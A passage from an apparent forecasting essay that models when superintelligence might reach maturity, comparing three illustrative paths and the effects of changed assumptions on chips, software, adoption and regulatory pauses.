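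Genewein and colleagues consider a slowdown plausible, especially after a serious accident or a public backlash. But they think internationally coordinated rules may be unrealistic, because countries and companies that hold back risk losing ground to those that don't. Binder similarly argues that if one country banned robots, another could allow them and become vastly richer within a few years, so some country would eventually do so.

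That argument is mainly about permanent bans, but a ten-year delay might be enough to push maturity past 2050. Chip factories and power stations are large, slow to build and hard to hide, so it would be easier for governments to slow the later stages than to stop people from sharing software.

### Three illustrative paths to maturity

The paths below are illustrations based on assumed inputs. Work on software, chips and adoption proceeds in parallel, so the slowest of them sets the date of maturity. Software takes six years to reach its limits, enough time for a millionfold gain if it improves tenfold per year. Computing power per dollar can still grow 10,000-fold after the first superintelligence arrives. That takes 23 years at today's rate, or eight if automated industry makes chips improve three times as fast.

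| Path | Arrival | Software levels off | Chips level off | Wide use | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival, fast industry | 2029 | 2035 | 2037 | 2039 | 2039 |
| Early arrival, slow industry | 2029 | 2035 | 2052 | 2049 | 2052 |
| Arrival in the 2040s, fast industry | 2043 | 2049 | 2051 | 2053 | 2053 |

If superintelligence arrives early and industry grows fast, electricity generation follows Binder's schedule and quadruples by 2035. In this scenario, new AI-run companies compete with old ones, governments adapt their laws within a decade, and superintelligence matures before 2040.

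If superintelligence arrives early but industry is slow, AI still transforms software and research in the 2030s, but robots remain scarce and chips improve no faster than they do today. By 2049 nearly everyone uses superintelligence, but the technology isn't yet mature, because the computing power each dollar buys is still growing 50% a year.

Arrival in 2043 would fit many of the survey dates better. Even with fast industry, maturity would then come just after 2050, because seven years is not quite enough to finish everything. With slow industry, it would come in 2066.

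Some assumptions matter a great deal on one path but hardly at all on another. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and gives the new date of maturity.

| Change | Early arrival, fast industry | Early arrival, slow industry | Arrival in the 2040s, fast industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2039 | 2052 | 2053 |
| Chips can improve only 100-fold | 2039 | 2049 | 2053 |
| Chips can improve a millionfold | 2040 | 2063 | 2054 |
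| Software takes 16 years to level off | 2045 | 2052 | 2059 |
| Wide use takes 30 years | 2059 | 2059 | 2073 |
| A ten-year pause before arrival | 2049 | 2062 | 2063 |

The limit on how far chips can improve matters most when industry is slow. A higher limit then delays maturity by over a decade, because there is more improvement left to make, but it adds only a year when industry is fast.

Wide use is the only part of the process that can by itself push all three paths well past 2050. If the first superintelligence arrives in 2029, there are 21 years for it to mature before 2050, which leaves room for a slow start or a pause of several years. If it arrives in 2043, software, factories and institutions would all have to change within seven years for it to mature by 2050. These dates are also somewhat early, because the calculation leaves out the time the last improvements would need to reach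 users.
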